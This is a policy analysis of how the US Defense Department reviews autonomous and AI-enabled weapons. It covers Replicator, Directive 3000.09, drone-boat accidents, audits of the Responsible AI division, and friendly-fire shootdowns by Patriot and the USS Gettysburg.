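In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The effort, which she called Replicator, was meant to match China with platforms that are "small, smart, cheap, and many", as Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Seven months earlier, Hicks had signed the current version of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and as Deputy Secretary she was the only official who could waive its senior review. Replicator was a likely place for fast buying to conflict with that policy.

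### What Replicator bought and delivered

In 2024 the department disclosed that Replicator included an attack drone, several smaller aircraft and software for controlling groups of drones. It kept other systems classified, including some for use at sea. DIU did much of the buying through commercial solutions openings and prototype OTAs, so testers' access to data depended on what DIU had negotiated. Replicator also paid to speed up purchases that the services had already begun.

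The U.S. Navy acquired drone boats by more than one route. It says it awarded a production contract in July 2024 for the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small boat made by BlackSea Technologies. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Dawn, reports that by August 2025 the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. It also reports that a rival, Saronic, had earned at least $20 million from prototype agreements.

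Replicator's 24 months ended in August 2025. Press accounts reported deliveries in the hundreds, well short of the promised thousands. Outsiders can't verify the total because some of the systems are secret. But senior review covers a type of weapon, so approving 3,000 copies should take officials about as long as approving 300.

The Trump administration continued the idea behind Replicator under a different name. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drone swarms, grew out of Replicator, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*. Replicator was a $1 billion programme. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the department's latest budget request includes $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms.

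### What officials have said about senior reviews

The public record is short:

- **March 2019:** a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. The directive was then more than six years old.
- **August 2023:** a senior official said the department had started the process under the revised directive, but that the details were classified.
- **September and October 2023:** a spokesperson twice declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.
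- **November 2023:** a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

All but the last of these appear in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026) noted that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Tan knows of no report that the US military has fielded an offensive one, and no official statement that it hasn't.

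No later public figure appears to exist for how many weapons have entered senior review, passed it, failed it or received a waiver. The department also has not said how it classified each Replicator system.

Congress may know more from the department's annual reports. But the requirement to notify Congress of each waiver became law only in December 2025, four months after Replicator's deadline, so it would not have applied if Hicks had waived the review for a Replicator drone in 2024.

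Some of this secrecy has a good reason, since an enemy who knew which American drones could attack without a radio link would also know which ones jamming could stop. But a count of reviews and waivers would reveal very little, and the department published one in 2019, when the number was zero.

### Did any Replicator system need senior review?

Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. She seems to have been mostly right about the publicly known ones. A drone can steer itself across an ocean without being an autonomous weapon under the directive, because the definition depends on who selects the target.

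| System | Job | Likely position under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (AeroVironment) | Attack drone that circles before it strikes | Semi-autonomous while an operator selects the target, so no senior review |
| Altius-600 (Anduril) | Drone that can carry sensors or a warhead | Outside the directive if unarmed; if armed, it depends on the software |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) and C-100 (Performance Drone Works) | Small reconnaissance drones | Outside the directive while unarmed |
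| GARC (BlackSea) | Uncrewed patrol boat | Outside the directive while unarmed |
| Group-control software (several suppliers) | Coordinates many drones at once | Unclear if it assigns targets to armed drones |

The Altius is the hardest of the aircraft to classify. Tan writes that it can carry out a whole mission on its own and could plausibly count as autonomous. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack. Tan attributes this restriction to both the drone's design and its operating procedure, and the difference between the two is important here.

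A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no intended autonomous mode. A drone whose software will not attack without the operator's consent probably qualifies, but a drone with a working autonomous mode that the manual tells soldiers to leave off probably doesn't, even if they follow the manual. Tan argues that the American military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. If that is literally true of any armed drone, its exemption looks doubtful.

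Swarms make the operator's role harder to assess. Anduril describes teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". If that operator had 30 armed drones and each proposed a target every two minutes, the operator would have four seconds per decision. The drones would still count as semi-autonomous because a human selected each target, so none would need senior review. They would have to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the department treats "appropriate" as a flexible term and has set no minimum time for each decision.

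A swarm could also become autonomous during a mission. In Tan's example, a brigade launches drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose.

### Is a lack of reviews good news?

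The directive may have worked even if no senior review took place. It discourages suppliers from removing the operator, because doing so triggers that review, and a supplier with 24 months to deliver has an obvious reason to avoid it. That may be why Replicator's known weapons were semi-autonomous. Those weapons still needed legal reviews and realistic testing.

A less reassuring interpretation is that a programme in a hurry also has a reason to describe a borderline drone as semi-autonomous. The services decide which of their own weapons to submit for review, and nobody outside the department can check their reasoning.

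For the weapons the department has named, the public facts fit the first reading better. Evasion would mean that somebody fielded a weapon with an autonomous mode without a review or a waiver, and no such case has surfaced. That is only modest reassurance, since the secrecy would hide such a case well. The best evidence would be the written explanations that programmes are supposed to keep of why each weapon is exempt, which Congress could request without making them public.

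The exemption may also be least likely to hold during a war. Replicator's planners had a war over Taiwan in mind, where jamming would probably lead commanders to ask for the same kind of update as the brigade with the Army's drone did. Senior review would then be needed during the fighting, when the Deputy Secretary would have the strongest grounds for waiving it.

It is unknown whether the other reviews kept pace. Finding out would require the date of each legal review and operational test, and the software version reviewers examined. None of this appears to be public for any Replicator system.

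### The accidents of 2025

A series of accidents and failed tests did become public. Not all involved Replicator systems, but they involved the same kinds of technology and often the same companies. The aircraft cases below come from The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

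| Date | System | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ghost-X | Fell out of control during Army training in Germany | Not reported |
| May | More than a dozen Navy drone boats | Went idle during an exercise | They did not follow instructions from Anduril's Lattice software |
| June | GARC | Accelerated under tow and capsized the support boat | Software failure and human error |
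| July | Saronic and BlackSea boats | One hit the other after it stalled | Software failure and human error |
| August | Fury, an uncrewed fighter | Engine damage before a planned test flight | Mechanical fault |
| August | Anduril interceptor drone | Crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon | Not reported |
| November | Two Altius drones | One dived 8,000 feet into the ground; the other spiralled down | Not reported |

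The sharpest warning came from the May exercise. After crews spent the night towing boats to shore, four sailors wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was corrected and vetted at once. The *Wall Street Journal* saw their report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the passage. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

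The following month, during the tow in California, the GARC surged forward, overturned the boat pulling it and threw the captain into the water. Its engine was supposed to be in neutral and its autonomy switched off until it was well out to sea. Rescuers got the captain out, and DefenseScoop reported that the Navy stopped the test early. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the surge to a command sent by accident. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), identifies the boats as part of Replicator. Replicator's deadline was less than two months away, and Manson writes that pressure was building.

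A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both involved breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That is a predictable risk when a military buys hulls from one company and software from another, because each product may pass its own tests and still fail when the two are run together.

After the July collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Testing served its purpose here, since the boats failed off California instead of in a war and DIU paused the contract as a result. Anduril similarly defended its own failures as an "essential and unavoidable part of the development process" in a statement quoted by DroneXL (2025), which is a fair defense for prototypes on a test range.

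But some checks came late. A safety review before the June test should have made sure that a stray command could not start an engine while people were towing the boat, particularly after the sailors' warning in May. The Navy had also signed its production contract for the GARC about a year before these accidents. Engineers can replace the software later, which makes buying hulls early less risky, but the Navy was buying boats by the dozen while still finding out whether software could control them safely.

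None of the published accounts describes a drone selecting the wrong target. The accidents therefore provide evidence about engineering and test safety, but almost none about whether senior review would have caught a targeting error.

### Who can say no under the 2026 reorganisation?

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth put most American drone programmes under one official, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the Deputy Secretary. The order, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), covers small aerial drones, drone boats, ground robots, counter-drone weapons, the software for autonomy and swarming, and the department's drone marketplaces. The manager also directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Current major programmes stay with the services, so the Air Force keeps Fury.

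The order never mentions Directive 3000.09, so it leaves senior review where it was. Authority now divides roughly like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a programme advances, and when it is ready for mass production | The portfolio manager |
| Safety certification standards | The portfolio manager |
| Oversight of operational tests | The portfolio manager, with the services' support |
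| Legal weapons review | The services must still ensure it |
| Senior review | The same four senior officials as before |
| Waiver of senior review | The Deputy Secretary |
| Changes to autonomy policy | The under secretary for policy, in coordination with the portfolio manager |

The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. This strengthens review because a tester who finds a fault now has one official to persuade, whichever service is buying the drone. The department's general counsel supervises the manager's lawyers, which gives the lawyers some independence.

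The drawback is that the official who can stop a drone is also responsible for delivering it quickly. The order tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". The under secretary for acquisition, whose approval an autonomous weapon needs before fielding, must also support the manager in buying drones. The Deputy Secretary chairs the board that steers the portfolio. Every official who takes part in senior review sits on that board except the under secretary for policy, who for now has the least stake in the schedule, though the Deputy Secretary can add members. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review and is the manager's boss. Hicks was in much the same position with Replicator, but the new portfolio is far larger.

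In August, the Navy added its own portfolio manager to work alongside the department's, according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could move authority again. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and have "service-like authorities", as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A preparatory team, Project Agincourt, is testing a model that moves money and decisions closer to frontline units. Its leader, Owen West, is on leave from running DIU.

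The command does not exist yet. Under a memo of 30 November, the target for its initial operations is 1 October 2027, and the team must discuss the proposed authorities with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee's draft defence act would create a similar command, but the Arms Control Association lists its duties as training, doctrine and preparing forces, and does not mention buying weapons.

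Nobody has said publicly who would review the new command's weapons. Under the current directive, senior review would stay with the same officials in Washington. But if "service-like authorities" include a service's duties under that directive, the command would arrange its own legal reviews and decide which weapons to submit for senior review. The same general could then oversee both the officer who wants an update that lets a drone choose its own target and the staff who decide whether that update makes the drone autonomous.

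## Do the offices responsible for ethical review have the means to do it?

A reviewer who is free to object still needs the time and expertise to find problems. In the US Defense Department, the Responsible AI Division is supposed to help with AI ethics. It is a small part of the CDAO, the department's central AI office. A 2023 memo gave the division ten posts. In February 2026 it had filled three, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which describes GAO's audit of Responsible AI, published that October.

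### What the division is for

The CDAO writes guidance and supplies tools, while the department's components (its services, agencies and combatant commands) apply them to their own systems. GAO explains that each component must also find its own money and experts. One of the first tasks the components completed was naming a Responsible AI lead. If the central division is short of people, the Army office buying a drone therefore has to work out more by itself, but the drone doesn't automatically go unreviewed.

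CDAO officials told the auditors that the division was supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment", testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy barriers. Combining these tasks is defensible because soldiers are more likely to use a drone that has been properly tested, and the department made much the same argument in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI. But the combination becomes awkward when an assessment goes badly, because the same few people are supposed to raise the problem and keep the project moving.

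### What ten components told the auditors

GAO surveyed ten components from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

Many of the questions concerned six "tenets" that the Deputy Secretary set out in a May 2021 memo to put the ethical principles into practice. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use a system, the product's life cycle, the validation of requirements, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. The main results, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives them, were mixed:

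| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
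| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said there were none |

The four cases without matching requirements are the most worrying. If the Army specified how far its drone must fly and how well it must resist jamming, but not how often it may mistake a tractor for a tank, a drone that often made that mistake could still meet every requirement. The Army would then have trouble holding its supplier to account, as Maven's managers did early on.

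These answers do not show that the four systems are unsafe or that they violate the tenets in practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still add requirements. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. Any weapon among the ten would still have to meet the binding rules in Directive 3000.09.

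The three "don't know" answers are also ambiguous, because another office may be responsible for monitoring and the person who answered may not have been told. But monitoring needs money and staff, and DIU had found in 2022 that military customers rarely set any aside. If the people running a project don't know whether monitoring will happen, they probably haven't budgeted for it.

Identifying risks is partly a good sign, because it shows that a team looked for them. The four teams that found none may have had a harmless product or an early prototype, or they may not have looked thoroughly.

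The sample is too small to support an estimate for the whole department. If GAO had picked ten uses at random and found the same four without matching requirements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to 74 percent. GAO did not pick them at random, so even that range is too precise. The officials who answered were also describing their own projects and had little reason to make them look worse than they were.

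More staff would solve only some of the difficulties, as two of the written comments show. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A larger central team could probably fix that. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An ethicist can't examine training data that the government never bought the right to see, so fixing this depends mostly on what officials negotiate before they sign a contract.

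### Three people and at least 378 uses of AI

By February 2026 the components had reported 378 uses of AI, and CDAO officials told the auditors that the real number was probably higher. If three people each worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing else, they could give each reported use roughly 13 hours a year.

Hegseth's 30-day target for new models would leave even less time for each review. If every use received a new version each month, the three would have about an hour to review each version, and the full team of ten would have about three and a half hours. Suppliers in DIU's pilot needed two to six hours just to fill in one ethics worksheet.

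Nobody expects the division to check every use of AI, and many of the 378 may be harmless office tools. But it could not take over reviews for components that lack their own reviewers.

CDAO officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the office restructured. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that the department eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about a tenth of the total, and that a hiring freeze stopped managers from filling vacant ones. The freeze may have contributed to the division's shortage, but the officials gave restructuring as the reason.

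Borrowing specialists from elsewhere in the department would also be difficult. In a December 2023 audit, GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills, so a manager who needed someone to check a drone's training data could not simply look up who was qualified. The department planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out GAO's recommendation. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update.

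Some officials GAO interviewed for its study of AI purchases had trouble getting data scientists to help evaluate suppliers' proposals. An office that can't find experts to help it choose a product will probably also struggle to find them to test later versions.

### The unfinished plan and the council that stopped meeting

The 2022 plan divided the work on Responsible AI into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and training staff. In April 2026, nearly four years later, CDAO records listed 29 of them as incomplete. Some of the 29 may be almost finished, and the lines of effort vary in difficulty, so the count is only a rough measure of progress. At the same average pace, the department would finish the rest around mid-2029.

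The plan also relied on people in different components sharing what they learned. The Responsible AI Working Council has been their permanent forum for this since May 2021, but CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including a generative AI toolkit that was also part of the effort to make AI safer. The team had few people and had apparently stopped the meetings to do other Responsible AI work.

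Officials in four components said that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny gives two examples. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the 2022 plan, and Air Force officials found it hard to learn from other components while building their own oversight system. Neither example involves an unsafe product that reached troops. The result was probably duplicated work and slower guidance, which matters more to an office with a short deadline.

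The council has met again since August 2025, but it has no charter to set out who does what or how often it must meet. GAO warned that the council could lapse again and recommended that the CDAO issue a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. It had done neither when NPR checked on 22 October 2026, but that was only eight days after publication, far too soon to call it a failure.

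Earlier promises give some reason for caution. In June 2023 GAO found that the department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. It recommended that the department write some and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. The department agreed with all four recommendations. By May 2025 the CDAO had a draft decision aid in internal review and several other plans, and GAO considered the main recommendation partly addressed. According to updates from late 2024 and early 2025, the three services were still waiting for the CDAO to issue its guidance, though some Navy commands had started drafting their own policy.

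In this guidance, a buyer of the Army's drone might have found a ready-made clause on access to test data or notice of retraining.

### What the inspector general found in 2024

The CDAO was poorly organised before Hegseth's push for speed. The DOD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024) found that the office still had no approved charter defining its responsibilities. The Deputy Secretary had ordered one by 1 June 2022, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it required and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy.

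The CDAO replaced four organisations in February 2022. The evaluators found more than 60 official documents that still listed one of the four as their owner, and the CDAO's draft policies would have incorporated or cancelled only six of them. A programme manager checking who was responsible for an AI rule could have found an office that had closed two years earlier. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

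The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It said it was already carrying out its AI strategy under working guidance and the lack of a formally approved plan had not hindered its work. But its acting policy chief accepted as "credible" the claim that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI. That claim is about benefits, so the evaluation is only indirect evidence about ethical review.

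The most basic gap appears to have closed. The CDAO finalised its implementation guidance before the DOD Inspector General published the evaluation, and GAO now cites a chartering directive for the office.

The evaluators had also planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI. After seeing the state of its policies, they narrowed their work to strategy and policy and said they would consider a separate evaluation of acquisition later. No such evaluation appears to be public. It could have shown whether weak central policy led to missing safeguards in particular purchases.

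### Does it matter who the AI office reports to?

On 14 August 2025, the day the audit's survey closed, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The office had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary since its creation. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion".

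Feinberg wrote in his memo that the change would unify AI work under one official, link research more closely to deployment and deliver capabilities faster, while preserving the CDAO's legal duties. Supporters described the combined organisation as a "powerful innovation engine". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the CDAO's main predecessor, thought moving an office away from the department's top leaders signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Other critics expected new bureaucratic barriers to fielding AI.

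Both sides were therefore arguing mainly about how to adopt AI quickly. The new arrangement has a clear weakness when the office wants to object to a risky project. The under secretary, Emil Michael, also runs the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that Congress did not set, and he led the talks with Anthropic over the use of Claude. A Responsible AI official who thought one of the board's waivers was unwise would normally have to object through Michael.

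The CDAO was never very independent, though. Since 2022 its instructions have included breaking down barriers to AI adoption. It previously reported to the Deputy Secretary, who can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, and Hicks held that post while she was promoting Replicator. The August 2025 move mostly added a layer between the office and the Deputy Secretary. The move could even help if Responsible AI staff now joined engineers' work earlier, when designs are easier to change, but there appears to be no public evidence that they do.

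DIU offers a precedent for moving such an office back up the reporting chain. It once reported to the same under secretary, and senior defence officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". In the defence act for fiscal year 2024, Congress directed DIU's head to report directly to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could consider a similar arrangement for the CDAO, or have GAO study how different reporting lines affect the department's ability to field AI safely and quickly.

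A better reporting line would not give these offices the staff they lack. The director of operational testing reports to the Secretary and Congress, but Hegseth still made cuts to the office.

### Is fast buying to blame for the shortage?

These audits show that the department's central capacity for Responsible AI is limited, but not that fast-track pathways caused this. GAO organised its survey by component and did not separate AI bought through OTAs or urgent requirements from AI bought through ordinary contracts. The inspector general reviewed policies, not purchases. It would be suggestive if all four projects without matching requirements had used fast routes, but the published results do not break them down by acquisition route.

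The inspector general's team finished its work in June 2024, and the council stopped meeting late that year. Neither Hegseth's software memorandum of March 2025 nor his AI strategy of January 2026 can have caused these earlier problems. The survey took place between the two orders, so the memorandum could have influenced some answers, but most of the ten projects had probably begun before it.

Faster buying can still turn a tolerable shortage into a serious one. Suppose an office can review five systems a month and receives four, so it keeps up. If faster buying raises the number received to six, a backlog grows by one system a month and reaches 12 after a year, when a new arrival waits more than two months for its turn. That delay might not hold up a slow programme, but on a fast one a commander has a working drone before its review is finished and will be strongly tempted to use it.

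In that example, the backlog forms even though the office has lost no staff and nobody has waived a rule. One more reviewer might be enough to clear it without slowing any purchase. To find out, the department would need to know how many reviews arrive each month and how long each takes. It does not appear to publish either figure for ethical or legal reviews.

### Britain's named officers

Britain relies more on named individuals. Responsible AI Senior Officers must ensure that staff follow JSP 936's principles. Naming them has a practical advantage over the American tenets, because a tester with a concern knows whose job it is to deal with it. But a senior officer with many other duties still needs specialists to interpret the test results, and appointing the officer does not provide them.

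The officers produced a report on their work in 2025. The report is a useful step towards openness, but it comes from the people responsible for the policy. Britain appears to have no outside audit that counts vacant posts and unfinished tasks as GAO did, so it is hard to say whether British reviewers are any better supported.

In January 2025 the Commons Defence Committee found weaknesses in the Ministry of Defence's digital infrastructure, data and AI skills, which gives some reason to doubt that the offices responsible for ethical review have the means to do it. The committee was mainly concerned that Britain was too slow to adopt AI. But a ministry that lacks people who can build military AI usually also lacks people who can check it, and it has to compete with technology companies for both.

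Britain's Integrated Procurement Model, the 2024 policy that set time limits for programmes, also does not explain how buyers should apply the commitments on responsible AI to a purchase, for instance as a requirement, a contract term or a condition of acceptance. JSP 936 still applies, but buyers have to connect the two policies without much help.

The model provides for experts to challenge a programme's assumptions at the outset. They could ask then how often a drone may mistake a tractor for a tank, if one of them knew enough about AI to raise the question. Because the model governs ordinary programmes, a British buyer could miss the question even when a purchase has not been declared urgent.

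## Would the slower route have caught more?

A British buyer can overlook the question about tractors even under ordinary procurement. If that happens often, critics may be blaming fast routes for weak review that the slower route would also have produced.

Weak review has three plausible explanations, and each predicts something different about ordinary programmes:

| Explanation | Prediction for fast routes | Prediction for the ordinary route | What should help |
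|---|---|---|---|
| The route removes checks | Worse review | Little change in the same year | Moving the programme to the ordinary route |
| The reviewing offices lack people | Worse review | Worse review | Hiring |
| Political leaders have lowered the requirement | Worse review from the date of the order | Worse review from the same date | A new order or law |

A staff shortage and a lowered requirement are hard to tell apart, especially when leaders lower the requirement by cutting staff, as Hegseth did at the operational testing office, DOT&E. As a rough guide, a short-staffed office should produce late or unfinished reviews, whereas nobody schedules the reviews if the requirement has been lowered.

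There is some evidence for each explanation. Operational testing is automatic for major programmes but not on the middle tier, so that gap does come from the route. The shortage of people affects every route, since the understaffed Responsible AI team serves slow programmes too. Hegseth did not distinguish between routes either when he called barriers such as test and evaluation "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The 2025 defence bill would also have rolled back some testing rules, according to Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*.

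Both problems are much older than the current drive for speed. In DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002*, the director wrote that pressure on cost and schedule was "motivating managers to skimp on testing". Four programmes departed from approved testing requirements that year, more than a decade before Congress created the middle tier. Only 11 percent of the civilian operational testing workforce was under 40, and at one test range 92 percent of the staff could retire within five years.

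### What testers knew about Patriot before 2003

The US Army developed Patriot, its main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, through the slower route. It fielded the system in the early 1980s after years of development and has tested upgrades ever since. Patriot's software follows programmed rules rather than learning from data, but it raises much the same problem as the Army's drone, because the software classifies an object and the crew has very little time to disagree.

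*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of running Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky may be full of friendly aircraft.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, warned against relying on automatic mode in 1992, after the Army had used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. He got nowhere. More warnings followed:

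- In a March 2000 exercise, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice. It made simulated attacks on friendly forces again in April 2002, according to Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.
- A series of operational tests found that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that upgrades never fully fixed this and that the information did not reach operator training.
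- The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

The newest version, PAC-3, completed operational testing before it deployed. DOT&E issued its report in October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq.

### How Patriot shot down two allied aircraft

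On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's equipment sent an identification query but received no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types used worldwide and were far too broad for Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave the aircrew no warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly,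 engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley's 2007 report says they had less than ten seconds. US Central Command blamed the transponder and said the crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules as one of the causes.

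Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. When electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Hawley explains that this amounted to an order to fire, because the batteries were still in automatic mode. The interceptor launched at the false track hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

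Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The board concluded that a largely automatic system, run by operators trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but not skies filled mostly with friendly aircraft. The Army's inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

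Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. By the same arithmetic as for the drone, testers would need about 61,000 flights without a mistake to show that the rate was lower, which is more than any test programme could fly. The exercises still provided a warning, perhaps because they put friendly aircraft into confusing situations more often than routine flying does.

The slower route did catch the problem, in that testers and exercise staff saw it before the war, but it did not force anyone to fix it. The introduction to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2003* discusses whether PAC-3 could fire two missiles in quick succession but does not mention the aircraft that Patriot had shot down.

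The deaths did not fully change this. The Army adjusted its training and added oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley reports that when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, partly meant to correct the faults of 2003, similar friendly-fire errors were "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to troops mostly omitted the human errors and stated that all was well. DOT&E found that a later test departed from its approved plan for lack of time and money, and that the Army could not test 18 of 102 critical tasks.

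### The Gettysburg shootdown

No public audit appears to follow an AI-enabled weapon along the ordinary route from requirements to combat. The nearest substitute is a Navy investigation of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which uses Aegis, a highly automated system that connects a ship's radars to its missiles. Aegis is a long-running programme that DOT&E oversees.

On 22 December 2024, four days after reaching the Red Sea area, the *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The ship's screens had shown the jets as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

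Task & Purpose reported that USS Gettysburg had faults in its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. Key systems had been failing for weeks, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group (TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The Navy blamed the misidentification on too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. It later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

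The case is weaker evidence than Patriot. A captain chose to fire, and investigators called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. They examined a crew and its equipment, not how the Navy had bought and tested Aegis. The case does show that a system can go through decades of ordinary procurement and still enter combat with identification equipment that isn't working, which a test report from years earlier could not have prevented.

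### Why nobody has made a fair comparison

Patriot and the *Gettysburg* are known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary programmes. A proper comparison would look at many programmes on both routes in the same year, but this would be difficult because officials do not assign programmes at random. They choose the middle tier for technology that they think can be ready within five years, and urgent routes for needs that cannot wait. Congress also restricts the choice, as it did in 2002 when it limited which programmes could use a newer, more flexible strategy.

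This sorting can reverse the result. In the hypothetical figures below, the fast route is worse for simple products and worse for complex weapons, yet looks better overall because it gets most of the easy work:

| Reviewed in time | Fast route | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Simple products | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Complex weapons | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All programmes | 72 of 100 (72%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

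With the opposite mix, the fast route would look worse than it is. An analyst could correct for this by comparing similar drones, but would need to know when reviewers examined each one and which version they saw.

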